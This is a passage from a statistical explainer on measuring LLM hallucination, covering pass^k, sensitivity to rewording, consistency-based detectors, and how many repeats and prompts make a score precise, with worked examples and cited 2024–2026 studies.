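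The vote can also hide a high error rate. If a model is right 40% of the time and divides the other 60% equally among three wrong answers, the right answer will win the vote given enough samples, but a user who asks once still has a 60% chance of getting a wrong answer.

Curran and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if they matched word for word, so answers that differed only by a comma were counted separately when finding the most common one. If all ten answers differed, they graded the one that came first alphabetically, which is an arbitrary choice. They also replaced eight refusals by Gemini with its next most common response, so those abstentions don't appear in the score.

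Across the ten runs, the more often a model's most common answer appeared, the less likely that answer was to contain a hallucination. The rank correlation was −0.891, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The calculation appears to compare ten averages, one for each level of agreement from 1 to 10. Averages hide the variation between individual answers, so agreement probably predicts whether a single answer contains a hallucination less well than −0.891 suggests. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was −0.596.

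### The mean, the majority and success every time

A tester who generates *K* responses per prompt can report several figures besides the mean. Let the per-prompt rate, *p*, be the probability that a model hallucinates on a given prompt, and assume that attempts are independent. The next table compares two models with a mean rate of 5%. One hallucinates 5% of the time on every prompt, and the other always hallucinates on 5% of the prompts and never on the rest.

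| Result over four attempts | Formula for one prompt | Every prompt fails 5% of the time | 5% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate | *p* | 5% | 5% |
| Errors in the majority (three or four) | 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ | 0.05% | 5% |
| At least one error | 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ | 18.5% | 5% |
| Success every time (pass^4) | (1 − *p*)⁴ | 81.5% | 95% |
| Success at least once (pass@4) | 1 − *p*⁴ | Almost 100% | 95% |

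*Pass^k* is the probability that a model succeeds in all of *k* attempts, while the more common *pass@k* is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. As *k* grows, pass^k can only fall and pass@k can only rise. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions of some code and keep one that works, whereas pass^k suits an automated process that has to handle the same kind of request every day without anyone checking. The mean success rate is the right figure for a person who asks a question once and believes the answer.

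If *c* of *K* generations succeed, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* generations in which every one succeeds:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{K}{k}$$

If a model succeeds in four of five attempts, only one of the five possible groups of four attempts is free of errors, so the estimate of pass^4 is 20%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would instead give 0.8⁴, or 41%. That method overestimates pass^4 on average because it treats a noisy estimate of the success rate as exact.

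The choice of summary could reverse the order of Models A and B. Suppose A's 60 hallucinations all come from 12 prompts on which it hallucinates all five times, while B's 40 are spread evenly, one to each prompt. B has the lower mean hallucination rate (20% against 30%), and there is no prompt on which most of its answers contain hallucinations, while A has 12. But all five of A's answers are free of hallucinations on 28 of the 40 prompts (70%), and B achieves this on none. A buyer could reasonably prefer A if someone can identify its 12 bad prompts and keep users from asking them.

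### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google benchmark that applies pass^k to tasks that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts in 20 subcategories, and some prompts include images. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each family built from one *seed* prompt.

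Every seed had to call for a single skill, so that a failure would show what the model couldn't do. At least one of five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5) also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers had to agree that the task was simple to explain, solvable with common sense, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt, and their *family pass@4* was 100%. Their *family pass^4* averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the two family scores differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

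Family pass^4 must require more than one correct answer to each of a family's four prompts, assuming that it and the error rate are plain averages over the same prompts. If one correct answer to each prompt were enough, a model that gets 4% of its answers wrong could fail at most 16% of the families, even if every error fell in a different family. It would score at least 84%, or 82% if the 4% is rounded, yet one of the top five models scored 80.5%. Requiring repeated correct answers also fits the stated aim of testing success across both repeated runs and related prompts. If the measure requires four correct answers to each prompt, a model needs 16 to pass a family.

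If passing a family requires 16 correct answers in a row, a model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently, would pass 61% of the families. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in particular families. Requiring more correct answers in a row also lowers the score of any model that isn't perfect, which explains part of the gap between the two family scores.

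The seed filter makes failures more common than they would be on simple tasks in general. But it isn't very strict, because five models with four attempts each have 20 chances to fail. A prompt that each model gets wrong on 5% of attempts would have a 64% chance of passing this part of the filter. The benchmark therefore contains many prompts on which models fail only occasionally, and a single attempt is likely to miss those failures.

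Humanity's First Exam tests logic, arithmetic, vision and instruction-following as well as false premises, so its scores aren't hallucination rates. A wrong count of coffee mugs is a false statement, but a reply can break a formatting rule without saying anything false. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

### Rewording the question

Families of related prompts also test whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, using 16 open models (the newest from the Llama 3 family of 2024) and eight benchmarks in multiple-choice form. They changed the prompt but tried to keep the question the same. For Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, they shuffled the answer options, and for TruthfulQA they shuffled the worked examples placed before each question. For Wiki-FACTOR, which tests facts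 from Wikipedia, they used a program to paraphrase the text, but nobody checked that the meaning stayed the same.

They use *prompt multiplicity* to mean that a model can answer individual questions differently under versions of a prompt that produce similar overall accuracy. Their main measure, *ambiguity*, is the share of questions on which a model picks different options under at least two versions.

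| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20% | 23% | 29% | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 22% | 35% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39% | 17% | 35% | 31% |

Reordering the options barely changed accuracy on Med-HALT, with a standard deviation of less than half a point for all three models. But Llama 2 changed its choice on 61% of the questions, about twice as many as Llama 3, which had the same accuracy. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as expected for questions built around common misconceptions, whereas many of the models seemed to be guessing on Med-HALT.

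An ambiguity of 61% means that the model's choice changed at least once across all the versions for 61% of the questions, not that a single rewording changes the answer 61% of the time. Adding versions can therefore raise the figure but not lower it. If a model picks its usual option 95% of the time, ten versions will produce at least one change on about 40% of the questions. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, refers to more than half of responses changing between correct and incorrect, but the 2026 definition also counts a switch from one wrong option to another.

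Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, found very stable averages in a different task. They gave models the title and year of a scientific paper and asked who wrote it. Their main score is the number of invented and missing authors divided by the number of different names in the real and model-generated lists combined. If a paper is by Ito, Khan and Lopez, and the model names Ito and Meyer, one of the four different names is invented and two are missing, so the score is 3/4. This score includes omissions, which are not hallucinations in the sense used so far. In this example, 1/2 of the names the model gave are invented.

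Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of wording by asking DeepSeek-R1 about 1,004 papers with three prompts: the standard one, one that stressed care and a researcher's needs, and one that cast the model as an authoritative expert.

| Prompt | Invented or missing authors | Invented share of names given |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| Emotional | 86.2% | 83.6% |
| Authoritative | 86.8% | 84.5% |

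These averages are compatible with the large changes on Med-HALT because gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions under two versions of the prompt:

| | Right under version 2 | Wrong under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right under version 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong under version 1 | 15 | 50 |

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions twice and gets 35% right both times, but 15 answers change from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If the model also switches from one wrong option to another on 30 of the 50 questions it gets wrong twice, its choice changes on 60 questions in total. Changes between right and wrong cancel out more reliably in large question sets. If 30% of answers change this way and both directions are equally likely, the typical difference in accuracy between the two runs is less than 2 points with 1,000 questions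 but almost 9 with 40.

Zhong and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed, so their averages could hide many changes or very few. Their averages probably hide fewer changes in individual scores than Med-HALT's do, because many of the papers were too obscure for any wording to help. For papers with at most two citations, all three models in the main study scored above 98%, and the prompt gave them no option to abstain. Some of the changes might not be due to the wording, since the team relied on temperature zero to keep everything else constant.

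Changing the format of the question had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o was asked who wrote these rarely cited papers, it got almost none right. When it chose among four complete author lists, it picked the right one about 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It still picked the right one about 65% of the time when each wrong list was the correct list with one author replaced by a real collaborator of the first author. A model can hold information that it doesn't produce when asked directly, so the hallucination rate for one format may be a poor predictor of the rate for another.

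Rewording can also shift the average score when most of the resulting changes go in the same direction. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. The paper attributes much of this drop to models having seen the original questions in training. If so, models have an advantage on the original wording that they lose on any equivalent version, and no gains offset the loss.

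Giving a model documents to work from doesn't stop its answers from changing with the wording of a question. Ganesh and colleagues added a search program that found Wikipedia passages for each prompt, and the models made fewer errors. But the program sometimes found different passages for different wordings, and some questions that a model had always answered wrongly now got answers that depended on the wording.

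### The same wrong answer or a different one

Two models with the same hallucination rate can differ in how often they repeat the same wrong answer. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers per prompt from four small open models on three sets of factual questions. They counted a prompt as hallucinated if none of the three responses contained the correct answer, then checked whether at least two of them agreed.

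The contrast was greatest between LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. On 69.8% of the prompts where both hallucinated, LLaDA mostly repeated one wrong answer, compared with 19.1% for Dream. When asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times. Dream answered *Bleak House*, "Dombey" and "Tale of Our Time", which isn't a Dickens novel. The two conventional models in the study, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were closer to LLaDA.

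The shares depend on the rule for deciding whether two answers agree. Darshan and colleagues first compared the words the answers had in common. Under a stricter rule based on meaning, the share of LLaDA's hallucinations that were repeated fell from 65–77%, depending on the dataset, to 20–44%. Dream's fell from 16–30% to 7–20%, so LLaDA's share was still higher. Three answers per prompt is also a small sample. When the team drew 18 per prompt from LLaDA, about a fifth of the hallucinated prompts moved from one group to the other.

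More samples allow a closer look at each prompt, but a study can lose this advantage by discarding prompts whose answers are nearly all correct or nearly all hallucinated. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, collected 150 answers to each of 200 prompts from each of ten small models, or 300,000 in all. The questions were about events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won the Tour de France. They excluded answers that admitted ignorance, then dropped every prompt to which a model had given fewer than five correct answers or fewer than five hallucinated ones. They needed several answers of each kind because their analysis compares distances between answers of the same kind.

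Keeping only prompts with mixed results removed 22.3% of the prompts on average, and 41.5% for the model Yi-1.5-9B. The average hallucination rate of 80.9% therefore describes only the remaining prompts. If the models had nearly always been wrong on the dropped prompts, the rate over all prompts would be about 85%, and if they had nearly always been right, it would be about 63%. For Yi, the published rate is 86.9%, but the rate over all prompts could be between about 51% and 92%. The ten models also lost different prompts, so their published rates are based on different sets of questions and aren't directly comparable.

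The filter also affects the conclusions. Ricco and colleagues kept only prompts that the same model could answer correctly, and they use those correct answers to argue that hallucinations come mainly from failures to retrieve knowledge, not from a lack of it. Five correct answers out of 150 is also a low threshold when a question has few plausible answers, because a model that names Spanish football clubs at random will sometimes name the champion.

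### Agreement as a detector

Repeated answers can be used to measure hallucination or to detect it. To measure it, a tester grades each answer against a reference and averages the results. A detector, which has no reference, samples several answers to a user's question and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model may be making something up.

The best-known detector of this kind uses *semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, if *q<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy is

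$$H=-\sum_c q_c\log_2 q_c$$

DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would form three groups, with an entropy of 1.58, the highest possible for three answers. If the model had given the same wrong date, 3 July, all three times, the entropy would have been 0. A correct date repeated three times would also give 0, so the detector cannot distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer. It can also wrongly flag correct answers when a question has several, such as "Name a river in France".

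Darshan and colleagues measured how much this matters using disagreement between answers, a simpler signal than semantic entropy. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random hallucinated prompt as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.96 for hallucinations that varied, but only between 0.34 and 0.55 for those that repeated. They acknowledge that this difference is partly circular, because they had used agreement to divide the hallucinations into these two groups. The gap was smaller with two other measures of how much the full replies differed, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

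Ganesh and colleagues tested four detectors on three benchmarks and came to a similar conclusion, that the detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness. The average scores differed significantly between questions with stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. That still suggests some link to correctness, but it makes sense that a detector of uncertainty works poorly on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, where most of the errors are stable.

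Detectors can look better than they are if the test leaves out errors that a model repeats consistently. Ricco and colleagues found that correct answers to a prompt tend to be closer in meaning to one another than hallucinated answers are. Once two thirds of the answers to a prompt had been graded, they used this pattern to label the rest, with an average F1 of about 0.91. However, they had already filtered out the prompts that a model almost always got wrong, including any to which it gave the same wrong answer 150 times.

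Catching a stable error usually takes information from outside the repeated answers. Signals from inside the model help a little. When Darshan and colleagues used the steps the diffusion models took to fill in a single answer, the AUC for repeated hallucinations rose to between 0.60 and 0.79. A second model may help more, if it makes different mistakes. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 248 of the prompts where both it and Dream hallucinated, and Dream gave inconsistent answers on 181 of those.

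## How much does repeating each prompt improve the average?

Sampling each prompt several times also makes a model's average score more precise, but only up to a point. Repeating a set of, say, 40 prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only those 40.

### Two sources of error

The *standard error* of Model A's 30% average is the typical distance between that figure and the average over an unlimited set of similar prompts. It includes error from both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers.

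Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it in a few steps. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the model's hallucination rate on prompt *i*. Over all the prompts that the tester might have written, *p<sub>i</sub>* has an average μ and a variance τ², the between-prompt variation. A single answer to prompt *i* gets the label 1 with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and 0 otherwise, so its label has variance *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). The average of this over all prompts is σ², the run-to-run variation. Averaging *K* independent answers to the same prompt shrinks the run-to-run part to σ²/*K* but leaves the prompt as easy or hard as before. The average for one prompt therefore has variance τ² + σ²/*K*, and the average over *n* independently chosen prompts has

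$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The term τ²/*n* comes from which prompts were sampled, and σ²/(*nK*) comes from which answers the model happened to generate. Adding prompts reduces both terms, but adding generations per prompt reduces only σ²/(*nK*).

For labels of 0 and 1, τ² and σ² add up to μ(1 − μ), which is 0.21 at a rate of 30%. How much repetition helps depends on how this total is split between them. If Model A always hallucinates on 12 of the 40 prompts and never on the rest, σ² is zero and repeating the prompts does not make the average more precise. If it hallucinates 30% of the time on every prompt, τ² is zero, and five answers to each of 40 prompts give as precise an average as one answer to each of 200.

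Suppose A lies between these extremes, with τ² = 0.10 and σ² = 0.11. The table compares A with Miller's example, in which the per-prompt rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so τ² = 1/12 and σ² = 1/6.

| Generations per prompt | Miller's example: cut in variance | Model A: cut in variance | Model A: standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 7.2 |
| 2 | 33% | 26% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 39% | 5.6 |
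| 5 | 53% | 42% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 60% | 47% | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 67% | 52% | 5.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few repeats. More repeats alone cannot bring A's standard error down to 4 points. To reach that level with five generations per prompt, the team would need about 76 prompts.

The team can calculate the standard error without knowing τ² or σ². It averages the five labels for each prompt, takes the variance of the 40 averages (about 0.122 for Model A), divides by 40 and takes the square root. To estimate σ², the team first estimates the run-to-run variance for each prompt. If a prompt's labels are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, their average is 0.2 and their variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This underestimates the run-to-run variance on average, because five labels vary less around their own mean than around the true rate, so the team multiplies by 5/4 and gets 0.20. It averages these estimates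 over all prompts to get σ², then subtracts σ²/5 from the variance of the 40 averages to get τ², which for Model A is 0.122 − 0.022 = 0.10.

### Five answers are not five prompts

It is tempting to treat Model A's 200 answers as 200 independent observations. The standard error would then be √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points, instead of 5.5. That calculation would be right for 200 different prompts with one answer each. Five answers to one prompt share its difficulty, so each extra answer adds less information than an answer to a new prompt would. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, the equivalent number of independent answers is

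$$\frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

For Model A, ρ is 0.48, so the 200 answers give about as much information as 69 independent ones. Pooling the answers as if they were independent understates the standard error more as *K* grows. With 1,000 generations per prompt, pooling would give a standard error of 0.2 points, while the correct figure would still be 5.0.

Sometimes the tester cares only about the prompts in the set, for example because they are the 40 requests that an automated service handles every day. The choice of prompts then adds no error. The variance is σ²/(*nK*), which gives Model A a standard error of 2.3 points, and the tester can make it as small as needed by adding repeats. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from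 "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The pooled standard error of 3.2 points is too large for the fixed set and too small for the wider population.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found errors of this size in real data. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site that checks submitted code automatically. For GPT-4.1, pooling all the runs gave a 95% confidence interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width was about 18 points for the average score on new problems and 4 points for the average score on those 99 problems. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

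They also calculated how much unlimited repetition could help each model. This depends only on the ratio of σ² to τ²:

| Case | σ²/τ² | Largest possible cut in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's example | 2 | 42% |
| Model A | 1.1 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, LeetCode | 0.71 | 23% |
| Median model, LeetCode | 0.34 | 14% |
| Qwen-Turbo, LeetCode | 0.05 | 2% |

Repetition helped little on LeetCode because, on average, a model passed or failed about 80% of the problems in all five runs. A set with more problems of middling difficulty would have benefited more. Most of the models also ran at a temperature of 0.3, which is fairly low. The scores are for working code, so the ratios may be quite different for hallucinations. (The 34% of variation that prompts explained in the study of code traps is a different quantity, because it pools 17 models.)

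### Why lowering the temperature is no cure

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variation, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

If a question has one right and one wrong answer and the software always picks the likelier one, a hallucination rate of 40% on a prompt falls to 0, and a rate of 60% rises to 100%. The run-to-run variation disappears, but the differences between prompts grow. In Miller's example, τ² triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If Model A still hallucinated on 30% of prompts at temperature zero, τ² would be the full 0.21, and the standard error would be 7.2 points however often the team repeated the prompts. With five ordinary generations per prompt, the standard error is 5.5 points.

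Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average. If the per-prompt rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, the model hallucinates in 33% of its answers at normal temperature. At temperature zero, it hallucinates only on prompts whose rate was above 1/2, which is a quarter of them, so the measured rate falls to 25%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025; revised 2026) found this kind of shift when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variation came from differences between runs at a temperature of 0.8, but from differences between questions at 0.2. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

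On some tests, the tester can remove the run-to-run part without repeating prompts. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and the tester can see the probability it gives to each letter, the probability of a wrong letter is the per-prompt rate. One pass then gives the same precision as unlimited repeats, which is 5.0 points for Model A. This method doesn't work if the model writes out its reasoning first or answers in free text.

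### The best number of repeats for a fixed budget

For a fixed number of answers, one answer to each of many prompts always gives the smallest standard error. But a new prompt also costs something, since someone has to write it, find a reference answer and check both. Let *c<sub>p</sub>* be the cost of a prompt and *c<sub>g</sub>* the cost of a generation, including grading. A budget *C* then pays for *n* = *C*/(*c<sub>p</sub>* + *Kc<sub>g</sub>*) prompts, and the variance of the score becomes

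$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)(c_p+Kc_g)=\frac{1}{C}\left(\tau^2c_p+\sigma^2c_g+K\tau^2c_g+\frac{\sigma^2c_p}{K}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on *K*. One rises with *K* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\times\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

When a prompt costs as much as 20 generations, the best *K* for Model A is √(1.1 × 20) ≈ 4.7, or about 5. When a prompt costs the same as one generation, the best *K* is √1.1, or about 1. In each half of the next table, the budget is just enough for the team's 40 prompts with five generations each.

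| Generations per prompt | Prompts, if one costs 20 generations | Standard error | Prompts, if one costs 1 generation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 6.7 | 120 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 45 | 5.9 | 80 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 40 | 5.5 | 40 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 33 | 5.8 | 21 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 25 | 6.5 | 11 | 9.8 |

If new prompts are expensive, any number of repeats between about 3 and 10 works about equally well, but repeating cheap prompts wastes much of the budget. Which case applies can depend on how answers are graded. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, generating and grading one may cost nearly as much as adding a prompt, and the tester should use more prompts and repeat each one less.

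Using the formula requires a value for σ²/τ², and real values may be well below Model A's. At the median ratio that Zhou and colleagues measured, five runs per problem are best only if a problem costs about 73 times as much as a generation. They recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate σ²/τ² roughly, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

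*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares repeating questions with adding new ones, using answers to 200 MMLU questions and allowing each plan the same number of model calls. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as asking new questions first and rewording them only once all 200 were in use.

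A tester can give more runs to prompts whose answers vary more, such as those a model gets right half the time, and doesn't need to repeat a prompt the model always gets right. *Position* (2025) proposes using Neyman allocation, an old method from survey sampling, to set the number of runs for each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its answers. A prompt with a hallucination rate of 50% gets about five times as many runs as one with a rate of 1%. Since nobody knows these rates in advance, the tester first runs every prompt a few times to estimate the standard deviations, then divides up the remaining runs accordingly.

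With yes-or-no labels, this procedure can bias the score. If a prompt's true rate is 10%, a first round of five answers has a 59% chance of containing no hallucination. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the prompt gets no more runs and counts as 0%. When the first round does contain a hallucination, further runs bring the estimate back toward 10%. Averaged over both outcomes, the recorded rate is only about 4%. It is safer to use the first round only for planning, then run every prompt at least once more and calculate the score from the new answers alone.

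Software can also end sampling early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped improving. In tests with ten runs planned for each of about 200 items, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points out of 100. It samples more cautiously when a score falls below 1%, to avoid missing rare successes. This protects against missing rare hallucinations only if the tester labels hallucinations 1 and other answers 0, as in the invented study.

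Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested a way of dividing a fixed budget of outputs between new tasks and repeats to increase precision. With 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their method's intervals were a median of 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

### Is one pass enough?

Artificial Analysis ran AA-Omniscience only once per model. Jackson and colleagues justify this by running a sample of models ten times each and finding that the standard deviation of each model's index was below 0.005. They don't give the unit, but the figure is probably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100. If it were in published points, almost nothing would have changed between runs, because changing one of the 6,000 answers from wrong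 to abstaining moves the index by 0.017 points.

Half a point is a small variation, but it measures only what happens when the same 6,000 questions are run again. The full standard error also has to allow for the choice of questions. Claude 4.1 Opus, which led at launch with 4.8, scored +1 on 36% of the questions, −1 on about 31% and 0 on the rest. The variance of a single answer's score is therefore 0.36 + 0.31 − 0.048², or 0.67, and the standard error of the index is

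$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.67}{6000}}\approx 1.06\text{ points}$$

The total standard error of 1.06 points includes run-to-run variation. If that variation contributes 0.5 points, the choice of questions contributes about 0.9, because the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the total. Even unlimited repeats would therefore lower the standard error only to about 0.9, so running each question once was a sensible choice. Using the half point as the margin of error would understate the uncertainty, since a 95% interval based on the total standard error runs from about 2.7 to 6.9 for the leader's index.

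Version 1.1 of the benchmark has half as many questions, so its scores are less certain. If each model again answers every question once, Claude Fable 5.1's net score of 46 has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Some benchmarks publish error bars that reflect only repeated runs. Messing gives the example of Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which models carry out 89 tasks on a computer's command line. The published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences between the programs that connect the models to the computer, the intervals overlapped in every pair. OpenAI has warned that intervals based on repeated attempts, which it uses in its own model reports, can be too narrow.

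One response per prompt is less adequate for a small prompt set. With 40 prompts, Model A's score would vary by about 5.2 points between runs, and generating five responses per prompt instead of one cuts the score's standard error by about a quarter.

### Why repetition matters more in a comparison

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In the LeetCode results, the choice of problems mattered about three times as much as run-to-run noise for the median model. The results differ because Wang measured the noise in the *difference* between two models on the same questions, where much of the effect of the questions cancels out. If a test contains unusually hard questions, both models score worse, and the gap between them may hardly change. Run-to-run noise doesn't cancel, because each model's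 answers are sampled separately.

Suppose we compare Model A with another model that has the same τ² and σ², and let *r* be the correlation between their per-prompt rates. The variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(2\tau^2(1-r)+\frac{2\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

| | Model A alone | Difference, *r* = 0.5 | Difference, *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from the choice of prompts (times *n*) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
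| Run-to-run variance at *K* = 1 (times *n*) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Largest possible cut in standard error from repeats | 31% | 44% | 71% |

With a correlation of 0.9, run-to-run variation in the difference between the models is 11 times as large as variation from the choice of prompts, although the two are nearly equal for Model A alone. Even at the median ratio from the LeetCode study, run-to-run variation would account for most of the variation in the difference between two such models if their correlation were above about 0.66. If a prompt costs as much as 20 generations, the best *K* rises from about 5 for measuring A alone to about 10 for this comparison, even though each repeat now requires an answer from both models.

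Wang's measurements show a similar gain. On the mathematics problems of MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half that from sampling the answers. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, comparing two typical models question by question reduced the standard error of their difference from 6 points to 4. Also averaging many answers per question reduced it to between 1 and 2 points. For two versions of one model in training, compared on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the run-to-run error.

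Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which most questions are either very easy or very hard for a given system. τ² and σ² are then each half of μ(1 − μ). At a rate of 30%, each is 0.105, close to the values for Model A. If the same questions are also hard for two systems, the effect of the questions cancels completely when their scores are subtracted. The two run-to-run variances add up to 0.21, which equals τ² + σ² for one system. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is therefore about the same as that of either score alone, a rule of thumb that fits most of Wang's data.

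The pattern has exceptions. At low temperatures the choice of questions can matter more, as on CRUXEval, and the rule of thumb fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing. All of Wang's data come from tests that measure correctness, so the results may not apply to hallucination scores that treat abstentions differently. A test with few repeats also needs the correction for small *K* described earlier. Without it, Wang's estimate of the variance from the choice of questions on MATH500 was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

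### Variation from the wording and the grader

The formula so far assumes one wording for each prompt and one grader. Two of the 2026 studies that Wang cites measure the effects of varying the wording or the grader.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompts of eight benchmarks in ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typos, extra spaces or irrelevant context, or paraphrasing the question. A single change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. The paper attributes up to half of the variance in a model's results to these changes, but each model answered each version only once, so that figure also includes run-to-run variation. The share due to the changes alone is therefore at most half for the models tested.

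If wording matters, it is better to use the repeats on different wordings. Suppose that 0.04 of Model A's between-prompt variance of 0.10 comes from the particular wording of each prompt, and only 0.06 from its subject. Five answers to the same wording give a standard error of 5.5 points. One answer to each of five wordings averages out part of the wording effect too:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06+(0.04+0.11)/5}{40}}=4.7\text{ points}$$

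This is lower than the 5.0 points that unlimited repeats of a single wording would give, but someone has to check that the new wordings still have the same meaning.

The choice of grader can matter more than either. Messing analyzed AILuminate, a test of whether models' answers are safe, using 141 answers and three grading models. Differences between the graders' average verdicts accounted for 44% of the variance. Another 29% came from differences in how particular answers or the wording of the instructions affected each grader's verdicts. Run-to-run variation contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the grader, the questions accounted for about 80% and the wording for less than 3%. Judging safety is more subjective than checking most facts, so results for short factual answers should be closer to those for MMLU, while results for long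 answers with borderline claims may be closer to those for AILuminate.

If the choice of grader typically moves Model A's rate by 3 points, the standard error rises from 5.5 to 6.3 points, and it stays above 3 however many prompts or repeats the team adds. Averaging three graders would lower it to 5.8. In Messing's safety data, using three graders and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single pass. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repeats cut the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single pass.

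## How uncertain is a score from a small prompt set?

The usual range around an average score extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For Model A, this is 30% ± 1.96 × 5.5 points, or about 19% to 41%. Under the *central limit theorem*, averages of a large number of independent observations follow a bell curve across repeated studies. 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle, so an interval built this way should contain the true rate in about 95% of studies.

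The method works well with thousands of prompts, but it can go badly wrong with a few dozen, especially if hallucinations are rare. Suppose a model answers 20 prompts once each and hallucinates on none of them. With one yes-or-no label per prompt, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

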